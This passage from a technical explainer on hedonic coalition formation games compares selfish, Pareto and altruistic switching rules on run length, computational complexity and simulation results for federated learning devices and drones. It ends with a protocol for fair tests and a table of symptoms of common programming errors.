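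A rule that stops after few switches may leave W low. When P, Q and R start alone, the Pareto rule makes no switches and W stays at 0, while the altruistic rule makes two and W reaches 6. Counting the switches needed to reach a given level of W is therefore more informative than counting the switches made before a run stops. In the game with a, b, c and d, the altruistic rule raises W to 12 in one switch, fewer than the Pareto rule needs, but never raises it to 20.

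### A long run and a short one

The next game has seven players. Hosts 1 to 4 value everyone at 0. D, G and H each value host 1 at 1, host 2 at 2, host 3 at 3 and host 4 at 4. D also values G and H at 10 each, and all other values are 0. Everyone starts alone, and the Pareto rule allows this run:

| Switches | What happens | Movers' new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | D joins hosts 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
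| 5–6 | G joins host 1, and D joins them | G: 1, D: 11 |
| 7–8 | H joins host 2, and D joins them | H: 2, D: 12 |
| 9–10 | G leaves for host 3, and D joins them | G: 3, D: 13 |
| 11–12 | H leaves for host 4, and D joins them | H: 4, D: 14 |
| 13 | G joins D, H and host 4 | G: 4 |

The run ends with D, G, H and host 4 together and the other hosts alone. Three switches would have been enough: H joins host 4, then D joins them, then G.

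Zech and Bullinger prove that such a shortcut always exists in additively separable games. If the Pareto rule can lead from the singleton partition to a final partition with k coalitions, it can do so in exactly n − k switches, which here is 7 − 4 = 3.

The proof first shows that each final coalition contains exactly one player who never moved. This is true of every coalition at the start. Players who have moved have positive payoffs, which never fall, so they never become alone again and no new coalitions form.

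A player who has not yet moved can leave only while it is alone. If others have joined it, the companion who has been there longest will veto its departure. That companion had a positive payoff on arrival, and it put no positive value on anyone who has left since, or it would have vetoed their leaving. It must therefore value the player who never moved, who is the only one still there from when it arrived.

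To build the shortcut, keep only the last switch of each of the other n − k players, in the original order. Each of them now goes straight from being alone to the coalition where it ends up. Three checks show that the Pareto rule allows these switches:

- Nobody can object to the mover's departure, because it was alone.
- Everyone it joins was also there when it arrived in the original run, and accepted it then.
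- Some players from the original coalition may be missing because they later left. The mover didn't value any of them above 0, or it would have objected, so its payoff is at least as high without them.

In the example, this keeps switches 11, 12 and 13. The proof does not give a fast way to find the shortcut in a new game, because it starts from a complete run, which may be very long.

### Runs of exponential length

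D has to move again whenever G or H finds a better host. If we added players whom D, G and H all valued much more, every rearrangement of those players could restart the whole sequence of moves.

Zech and Bullinger use this idea to build a game with m groups, where group 1 has one player, group 2 has two, and so on. The game also has m + 1 hosts, who never move and don't mind who joins them. Players value members of higher groups so highly that following them outweighs everything else, but members of higher groups value players in lower groups at 0 and can leave them freely.

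The groups below group i go through their full routine twice, once before group i spreads out over several hosts and once before it gathers at one host again. Each additional group therefore at least doubles the number of switches, and the run has at least 2ᵐ⁻¹ of them. With 20 groups, there are 231 players and at least 524,288 switches, although 210 would be enough to reach the same final partition. (The number of players grows with the square of m, so the run length is exponential in roughly the square root of the number of players.)

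Every switch in this run is a Pareto switch, so the selfish and altruistic rules also allow it. Therefore, none of the three rules guarantees a short run from the singleton partition in every additively separable game. The result doesn't show that long runs are common, or that players who always choose their best option would follow one.

The construction depends on one-sided values, where one player values another above 0 and the other values it at exactly 0. If r players have such a value for someone, Zech and Bullinger give a procedure that needs at most rʳ + n Pareto switches:

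1. The players without one-sided values take turns to move if they can. Anyone who joins a coalition now has a companion who likes it and will veto its departure.
2. The r remaining players take turns to join the best available coalition that contains someone from step 1.
3. Any further Pareto switches follow in any order. Only the r players can still move, and only among at most r coalitions, which limits the number of partitions to rʳ.

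With 100 players, the limit is 127 switches if r is 3 but more than 10 billion if r is 10.

In symmetric games r is 0, and every Pareto run from the singleton partition takes at most n switches. A player who joins a coalition must like somebody there, and that member likes the player equally and won't let them leave. Each player therefore moves at most once, as Gairing and Savani point out in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*. From any other start, the run takes at most 2n switches if players never join a coalition in which they like nobody.

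### A limit for whole-number payoffs

Under the altruistic rule, W rises with every switch. If all payoffs are whole numbers, it rises by at least 1 each time, so

number of switches ≤ highest W − starting W.

In the game with A, B and C, this gives a limit of 8 switches from the singleton partition, but the longest run has only three: A joins B, A leaves for C, and B joins them. If payoffs have two decimal places, multiplying them all by 100 makes them whole numbers but also makes the limit 100 times as large.

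The highest W is often hard to compute, but in an additively separable game it can't exceed the sum of the positive joint values of all pairs. If no value is above V, that sum is at most n(n − 1)V. Twenty players who start alone and have values up to 5 therefore make at most 1,900 switches.

The same limit applies to the Pareto rule, because each Pareto switch also raises W. It doesn't apply to the selfish rule in general, since selfish switching may never end. But in symmetric games with whole-number values, each selfish switch raises W by at least 2, which halves the limit.

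W can fall if a mover needs the consent of the coalition it joins but not of the one it leaves. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe still bound the number of switches when the players use at most one nonnegative value. For example, if every value is 1 or −1, a run has at most 5n(n − 1)/2 switches, or 950 for 20 players.

These limits are useful when the values are small, but they can be exponential in the space needed to write the game down. A nine-digit number takes only nine times as much space as a one-digit number, but it can be more than 100 million times as large. For ten players who start alone, raising the largest value from 9 to 999,999,999 raises the limit from 810 to about 90 billion. Ten players can form only 115,975 partitions, and no partition can recur, so the number of switches must be lower than that. In larger games, the number of partitions is also very large.

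Large values can weaken the limits on the number of switches and also make actual runs very long. In Zech and Bullinger's game with 231 players, the largest value has 521 digits.

### The difficulty of finding a local optimum

The altruistic rule is a form of local search. It compares a partition with those one switch away, moves to one with a higher W, and stops at a local optimum, where no single switch would raise W. Each step is easy to compute, but the search may take very many steps.

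The complexity class PLS, for "polynomial local search", contains problems in which a fast method can always find a better neighbour of any given solution or confirm that there is none. Gairing and Savani proved that finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game is PLS-complete, starting from a simpler problem called the party affiliation game. In that game, each player joins one of two parties and wants to be with the players it likes and away from those it dislikes. Finding a division in which nobody wants to change parties was already known to be PLS-complete.

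A coalition game allows more than two groups, which can make a stable partition trivial to find. For example, if all the players dislike each other, the partition that puts each player alone is stable. Gairing and Savani therefore add two special players who hate each other and whom everyone else values enormously and equally. In a stable partition, each ordinary player is with one of the two, so there are exactly two coalitions. Because ordinary players value the two equally, their choice between the coalitions depends only on the other ordinary players, so a stable partition solves the party affiliation game.

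The result also applies to the altruistic rule, through symmetrised values, and it covers every method, including those that don't switch players one at a time. Finding a local optimum is still probably easier than finding the highest W, since no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. But a fast general method would also settle several long-standing open problems.

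Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe use the same reduction to show that selfish switching in symmetric games can take exponentially many switches. They also adapt a known example to show that this can happen even when the coalition being joined must consent.

Whether a stable partition is easy to find in a symmetric game depends mainly on who can stop a player from leaving:

| What a switch requires besides the mover's gain | Finding a stable partition |
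|---|---|
| Nothing (the selfish rule) | PLS-complete |
| Everyone in the coalition joined accepts | PLS-complete |
| Everyone in the coalition left accepts | Fast |
| Everyone in both coalitions accepts (the Pareto rule) | Fast |
| In each coalition, the other members do not lose in total | PLS-complete |

A single member's veto over leaving can keep a player in a coalition permanently, which keeps the sequence of switches short. A veto over entry doesn't have this effect. In the last row, both coalitions have a say, but members who would gain can outweigh those in the same coalition who would lose, so a player may still move many times.

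In additively separable games that aren't symmetric, a program can avoid long Pareto runs by building a stable partition directly, if individual rationality isn't required. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues give an algorithm for this, which corrects one that Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) proposed in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*.

It is also hard to predict how long a run will take. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022) prove in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* that deciding whether switching converges within a given time limit can be computationally hard, even when payoffs stay fixed.

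If the players' values change after a run has ended, the number of switches also matters because it reflects how much the players must reorganise. In *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) look for a new stable partition close to the old one, so that few players have to move. They analyse how hard it is to compute such partitions in additively separable games, focusing on kinds of stability based on switches by single players.

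## What simulations of the three rules have found, and how to run a fair test

Two studies each compare all three rules on a single system, federated learning devices in one and drones in the other. In both, the altruistic rule reached the highest total welfare but was not the fastest.

### Devices choosing servers

Chu and colleagues place 6 to 18 devices and four edge servers at random in a square kilometre, with 5 MHz of bandwidth to share. A device's payoff has three parts:

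- a share of the server's payment for training, in proportion to the data the device trains on
- a fixed reward for taking part
- a congestion charge that rises with the square of the combined upload rate at the server

The payment for training grows with the square root of the members' combined data, so four times as much data earns only twice the payment. Each device trains on as much data as it can in the time left after uploading its results. If another device joins and the server's bandwidth stays the same, each member uploads more slowly and so trains on less data.

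The comparison includes a baseline without switching, in which devices choose a server by location and reward and stay there while the system optimises the bandwidth. Averaged over 800 runs, the altruistic rule gave the highest total payoff for every number of devices, whether the congestion charge was low or high. The baseline gave the lowest, and the Pareto rule did only slightly better. With a high charge, the total payoff rose and then fell as more devices took part, because every device has to join a server even if it reduces the others' payoffs by more than it contributes.

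The altruistic rule converged "a little slower" than the other two. The plot's horizontal axis counts global aggregations, when the central server combines all the results. One device may propose a switch at each aggregation, so the plot measures speed by proposals tested rather than switches made. With 12 devices and 4 servers, each device can propose moving to 3 other servers, which makes 36 possible proposals. Testing each once would take 12 minutes at 20 seconds per aggregation.

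Chu and colleagues also trained real models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the altruistic rule raised accuracy by up to 3% over the other schemes. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the selfish and Pareto rules performed about equally well. The models learned faster under the altruistic rule, although the switching took longer to settle.

### Why the Pareto rule hardly moves

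A simplified version of this payoff formula shows why the Pareto rule stays so close to the baseline. Suppose four identical devices choose between two servers, with no congestion charge. Server 1 gives its m devices a total payoff of 10√m, split equally. Server 2 gives each device a fixed payoff of 4.5.

| Devices at server 1 | Payoff of each device at server 1 | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.0 |
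| 1 | 10.0 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Under the selfish rule, all four devices end up at server 1, because even the fourth gets 5 there instead of 4.5. Much of what each newcomer gains comes out of the others' shares. The altruistic rule counts this loss and leaves one device at server 1, which gives the highest W.

Under the Pareto rule, any device already at server 1 vetoes newcomers, and no device there prefers to leave. The run therefore ends where it started unless server 1 was empty. If all 16 starting assignments are equally likely, W averages 22.4 at the start and 22.7 at the end, so the Pareto rule's score mostly measures the quality of the starting partition.

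In this example the selfish rule does worst, with a W of 20, whereas in the experiments of Chu and colleagues the Pareto rule stayed near the bottom. Which of the two rules does better depends on the prices and rewards, so a result from one set of parameters may not hold for another.

### Drones choosing tasks

Lu and colleagues assign 4 to 20 drones to tasks and average the results over 500 random scenarios. A team's revenue rises with its combined working speed up to the speed the task needs, then falls because extra drones are wasted. The model subtracts a flight cost for each drone and each unit of time, and the members split what remains according to the Shapley value.

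For example, suppose a task is worth 10, needs a speed of 3 and has a maximum speed of 6, and each drone has a speed of 1.5. One drone earns 5, two earn 10 and three earn 5 again. The total flight cost is the same in each case, say 0.5, because twice as many drones finish in half the time. After that cost, the teams have totals of 4.5, 9.5 and 4.5, and each member gets 4.5, 4.75 or 1.5. A third drone would lower the team's total by 5, but a selfish drone that gets less than 1.5 elsewhere would still join.

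With 20 drones, the total payoff rose with the number of tasks under all three rules, but more slowly under the Pareto rule than under the other two. The altruistic-type rule had the highest total payoff in the three main settings, with 10, 15 and 20 drones.

When Lu and colleagues kept the number of tasks low and varied the number of drones, the three rules gave similar totals. At one level of flight cost, the total peaked at 14 drones and then declined. Every drone must join a team, as in the system of Chu and colleagues, so surplus drones end up in teams that don't need them. No switching rule can avoid this waste, which may be why the choice of rule made little difference.

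In a test with 10 drones and 5 tasks, the altruistic-type rule needed more iterations than the other two but ended with a higher total. Lu and colleagues conclude that it has no advantage in speed.

Anyone who repeats the experiment will have to resolve some inconsistencies. The small case has four tasks in the text but five in the captions. The flight cost is between 0.4% and 1% of a task's value in the set-up, but appears as 0.6 and 1 in the results, presumably with the percent sign missing. There are two versions of the formula for excess speed. In the example above, one gives three drones a revenue of 5 and the other gives them −5. Only the first is continuous with the peak of 10. Lu and colleagues have published their code, which should show what they ran.

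They also don't say whether the selfish and Pareto runs use their algorithm's extra restriction on which drones may move. If those runs don't use it, the experiment compares their algorithm's rule plus the restriction with the selfish and Pareto rules alone.

### Newer studies

More recent papers tend to adopt an altruistic-type rule and compare the whole system with something else, which says little about the rule itself.

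In *FedCure* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues group devices so that the mix of data at each edge server resembles the mix at the others. A device switches servers only if this lowers the average difference between the servers' mixes. They argue that this switching rule avoids the inefficiencies of selfish and Pareto preferences, but their experiments compare the whole system with two clustering methods and two scheduling methods. The system was up to 5.1 times as accurate as those methods. It also schedules the groups and sets the devices' processor speeds, so the improvement can't be credited to the switching rule alone.

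The same problem affects *Coalition Formation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning Enabled Channel Estimation*, which reports a 20% improvement in accuracy from a system that combines altruistic grouping with reinforcement learning, smaller models for weak devices and a better starting point for training. One comparison does isolate a single choice. Letting users decide from local information, instead of having a central program decide, lowered accuracy by about 2.5% at one signal strength.

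In *UAV-Assisted Multi-Task Federated Learning with Task Knowledge Sharing*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let a drone transfer to another group, or two drones swap groups, if the move raises the network's total utility. Swaps are useful because each task needs a minimum number of drones. When two groups are both at their minimum, neither can give up a drone through a transfer, but they can still exchange drones.

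Swaps can also free a run that is stuck for other reasons. In the four-player trap, where the altruistic rule stops at a W of 4, exchanging players 2 and 3 raises W to 20 in one step. Adding swaps can only remove stopping places, and it never removes a partition with the highest W. (A particular run may still end lower, because it may take a different path.)

Yang and colleagues call their solution "suboptimal", but their simulation has only 10 drones and two tasks. There are at most 1,024 ways to assign the drones, so a program could check every assignment and measure how far the solution falls short of the best one.

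### How far the evidence goes

The main results of both comparisons favour the altruistic rule partly because they score total welfare, which every altruistic switch raises. The rule's high score is therefore unsurprising, although the four-player trap shows that it doesn't always win. A test that scored the welfare of the worst-off player could rank the rules differently.

Chu and colleagues also report that the trained model's accuracy and the servers' profits were highest under the altruistic rule, which doesn't aim at either directly. This is better evidence that the rule is useful in their system, although both outcomes depend on the amount of training data, and more data also raises the devices' payoffs.

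The evidence that the selfish rule converges is weaker. Both studies show that the average total levels off, but this can happen while every run continues to cycle. In the earlier game where F keeps following L, W alternates between 8 and 6. Suppose we run this game 800 times, picking players and destinations at random. The runs switch at different times, so before long about half are at 8 and half at 6 at any moment. The average settles near 7 and typically varies by only a few hundredths, even though every run is still cycling.

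Chu and colleagues' main loop has no limit on the number of rounds. Their proof for the selfish rule assumes that switching ends, so it would have been useful to count in how many of the 800 simulation runs it did.

The baseline is also an inexact control, because its devices choose servers by location and reward, while the switching runs start from random choices. Any difference in their results therefore combines the effects of switching and of a different start. A clearer control would keep each run's random starting partition and optimise only the bandwidth.

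Neither study reports the highest possible total, so a reader can't tell whether the altruistic and selfish rules reach 99% and 95% of the optimum, or 60% and 56%. A program could find the optimum by checking every assignment of devices to servers. With 8 devices and 4 servers, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 assignments, so this would take about a minute per scenario if finding the best bandwidth for each assignment takes a millisecond. With 12 devices, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 assignments, and checking them would take under five hours.

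The two studies make it reasonable to try the altruistic rule first in similar systems where total welfare is the goal. They don't establish a general ranking, because each covers one family of payoff formulas and a limited range of parameters.

### A protocol for a fair test

1. **Test the program on games with known answers.** In the game with A, B and C, the selfish rule must stop only at a W of 6 and the altruistic rule only at 8. In the game with F and L, the selfish rule must never stop if it starts from {L,X}, {F,Y}.

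2. **Give every rule the same starts.** Use the singleton partition and a set of random partitions, and save them so that each rule begins from exactly the same ones. Include the total at the start in the results, as a baseline without switching.

3. **Give every rule the same order of play.** If the program picks players at random, draw the list of picks in advance and use it for all three rules. Also state how a player chooses between several permitted switches. A rule that examines every destination has an advantage over one that examines a single random destination.

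4. **Require a strict improvement.** Make the gain exceed the same small threshold under every rule, such as a billionth of a typical payoff.

5. **Check the final partition in full.** Try every player with every destination, including going alone if the game allows it. Use the original payoffs, without history sets or filters. For small games with friends and enemies, *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* provides a second opinion: the user draws the friendships, enters a partition and chooses which kind of stability to test.

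6. **Set a cap and count the unfinished runs.** *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) does this in a different model, where agents look for texts they can agree on. It counts a run as non-converging after 10,000 iterations. Some runs failed to converge whenever agents were not altruistic and a setting called "coalition discipline" was on, while all other combinations converged. An average alone would have hidden this pattern.

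7. **Keep unfinished runs in the results.** Leaving them out favours rules that cycle in difficult games. Their last partition is a poor measure, however, because it depends on where the cap falls. In the game with F and L, it could be worth 8 or 6. The average W over the last part of the run, here 7, is more informative.

8. **Find the exact optimum in small cases.** Report each rule's W as a share of it if the optimum is positive and zero has a clear meaning, and otherwise report the difference.

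9. **Measure more than the total.** Record the lowest payoff and the number of players who are worse off than they would be alone. In systems where everyone must join a group, compare with the payoff from not taking part. For speed, record switches, proposals tested and payoffs calculated.

10. **Report the spread and the differences within each scenario.** Suppose two rules reach 100 and 102 in one scenario and 40 and 42 in another. The totals vary by 60, but the second rule is ahead by exactly 2 both times. Separate averages with wide error bars would hide this. The share of scenarios that each rule wins is also useful, because a few very large wins can raise an average.

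### Finding the optimum

A program can find the highest W in a hedonic game without listing every partition, by first calculating the total payoff of each possible coalition. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) gives the number of coalitions as 2ⁿ − 1 for n players, or 1,048,575 for 20 players. It also notes that agents who share this work can waste much of it by repeating each other's calculations. With one earlier method, they make n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ calculations in total, about ten times as many as needed for 20 players.

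The program then finds the best partition of every pair of players, every group of three, and so on. For each group, it tries every coalition that contains the group's first member and adds the best total for the remaining members, which it has already computed. With 20 players this takes about 1.7 billion steps, far fewer than the roughly 52 trillion possible partitions. More advanced solvers discard unpromising coalitions early. One is SMART, which *Overlapping Coalition Formation for Resource Allocation in Post-Disaster Rescue UAV Swarms* (2025) describes as a centralised method that finds the global optimum.

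This shortcut works only if each coalition's total does not depend on how the players outside it are grouped. When coalitions share bandwidth, the program has to evaluate whole assignments instead.

### A small test by hand

The game with A, B and C has only five partitions, so a test can start from each of them. The players take turns in the order A, B, C. Under the selfish and Pareto rules, each player makes the permitted switch that gives it the highest payoff. Under the altruistic rule, each player makes the permitted switch that gives the highest W.

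| Starting partition | Starting W | Final W, selfish | Final W, Pareto | Final W, altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| {A,B}, {C} | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| {A,C}, {B} | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| {B,C}, {A} | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| {A,B,C} | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 3.2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The selfish and Pareto rules have the same average, but the selfish rule always ends at 6, while the Pareto rule ends anywhere from 2 to 8. A table of averages would make them look equivalent.

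The other measures separate them further:

| | Selfish rule | Pareto rule | Altruistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of switches | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Average share of the highest W | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Runs that end with B worse off than alone | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The altruistic rule has the highest total and makes the most switches, much as in the two larger studies. It also leaves B with −1 every time, which can't be seen from the total or the number of switches.

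### Symptoms of common errors

Several of the results proved earlier can also serve as tests for a simulation program. If a run contradicts one of them, either the program has a mistake or the game doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

An easy mistake under the altruistic rule is to count only one of the two coalitions a move affects. *Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints* describes its order as considering only the combined payoff within the player's own coalition. If a programmer takes this literally, a player can move whenever its new coalition has a higher total than its old one. A player could then leave a pair worth 6 for a team worth 10 and reduce that team's total to 7. The program would allow this because 7 is more than 6, but if the abandoned partner gets 0, W falls from 16 to 7.

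| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| W falls during an altruistic run | The program counts only one coalition, or the switch affects a third one |
| A Pareto run returns to an earlier partition | The program accepts ties or doesn't ask the coalition being left |
| The altruistic test rejects a switch that the Pareto test allows | One of the two tests is wrong, or they use different payoffs |
| A selfish run returns to an earlier partition in a symmetric additively separable game | The program accepts ties, or rounding errors look like gains |
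| A selfish run stops with a player worse off than alone | The program doesn't offer going alone as an option |
| A Pareto run from the singleton partition leaves someone worse off than alone | The program ignores a veto |
| The final check finds a switch that the rule allows | The run stopped after a quiet spell, or a filter or history set blocked the switch |
| A rule's W is higher than the "optimum" | The search for the optimum left out some partitions or used different payoffs |
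| Renumbering the players changes the average result | The order of play or the way of breaking ties favours some players, so the test needs more orders |
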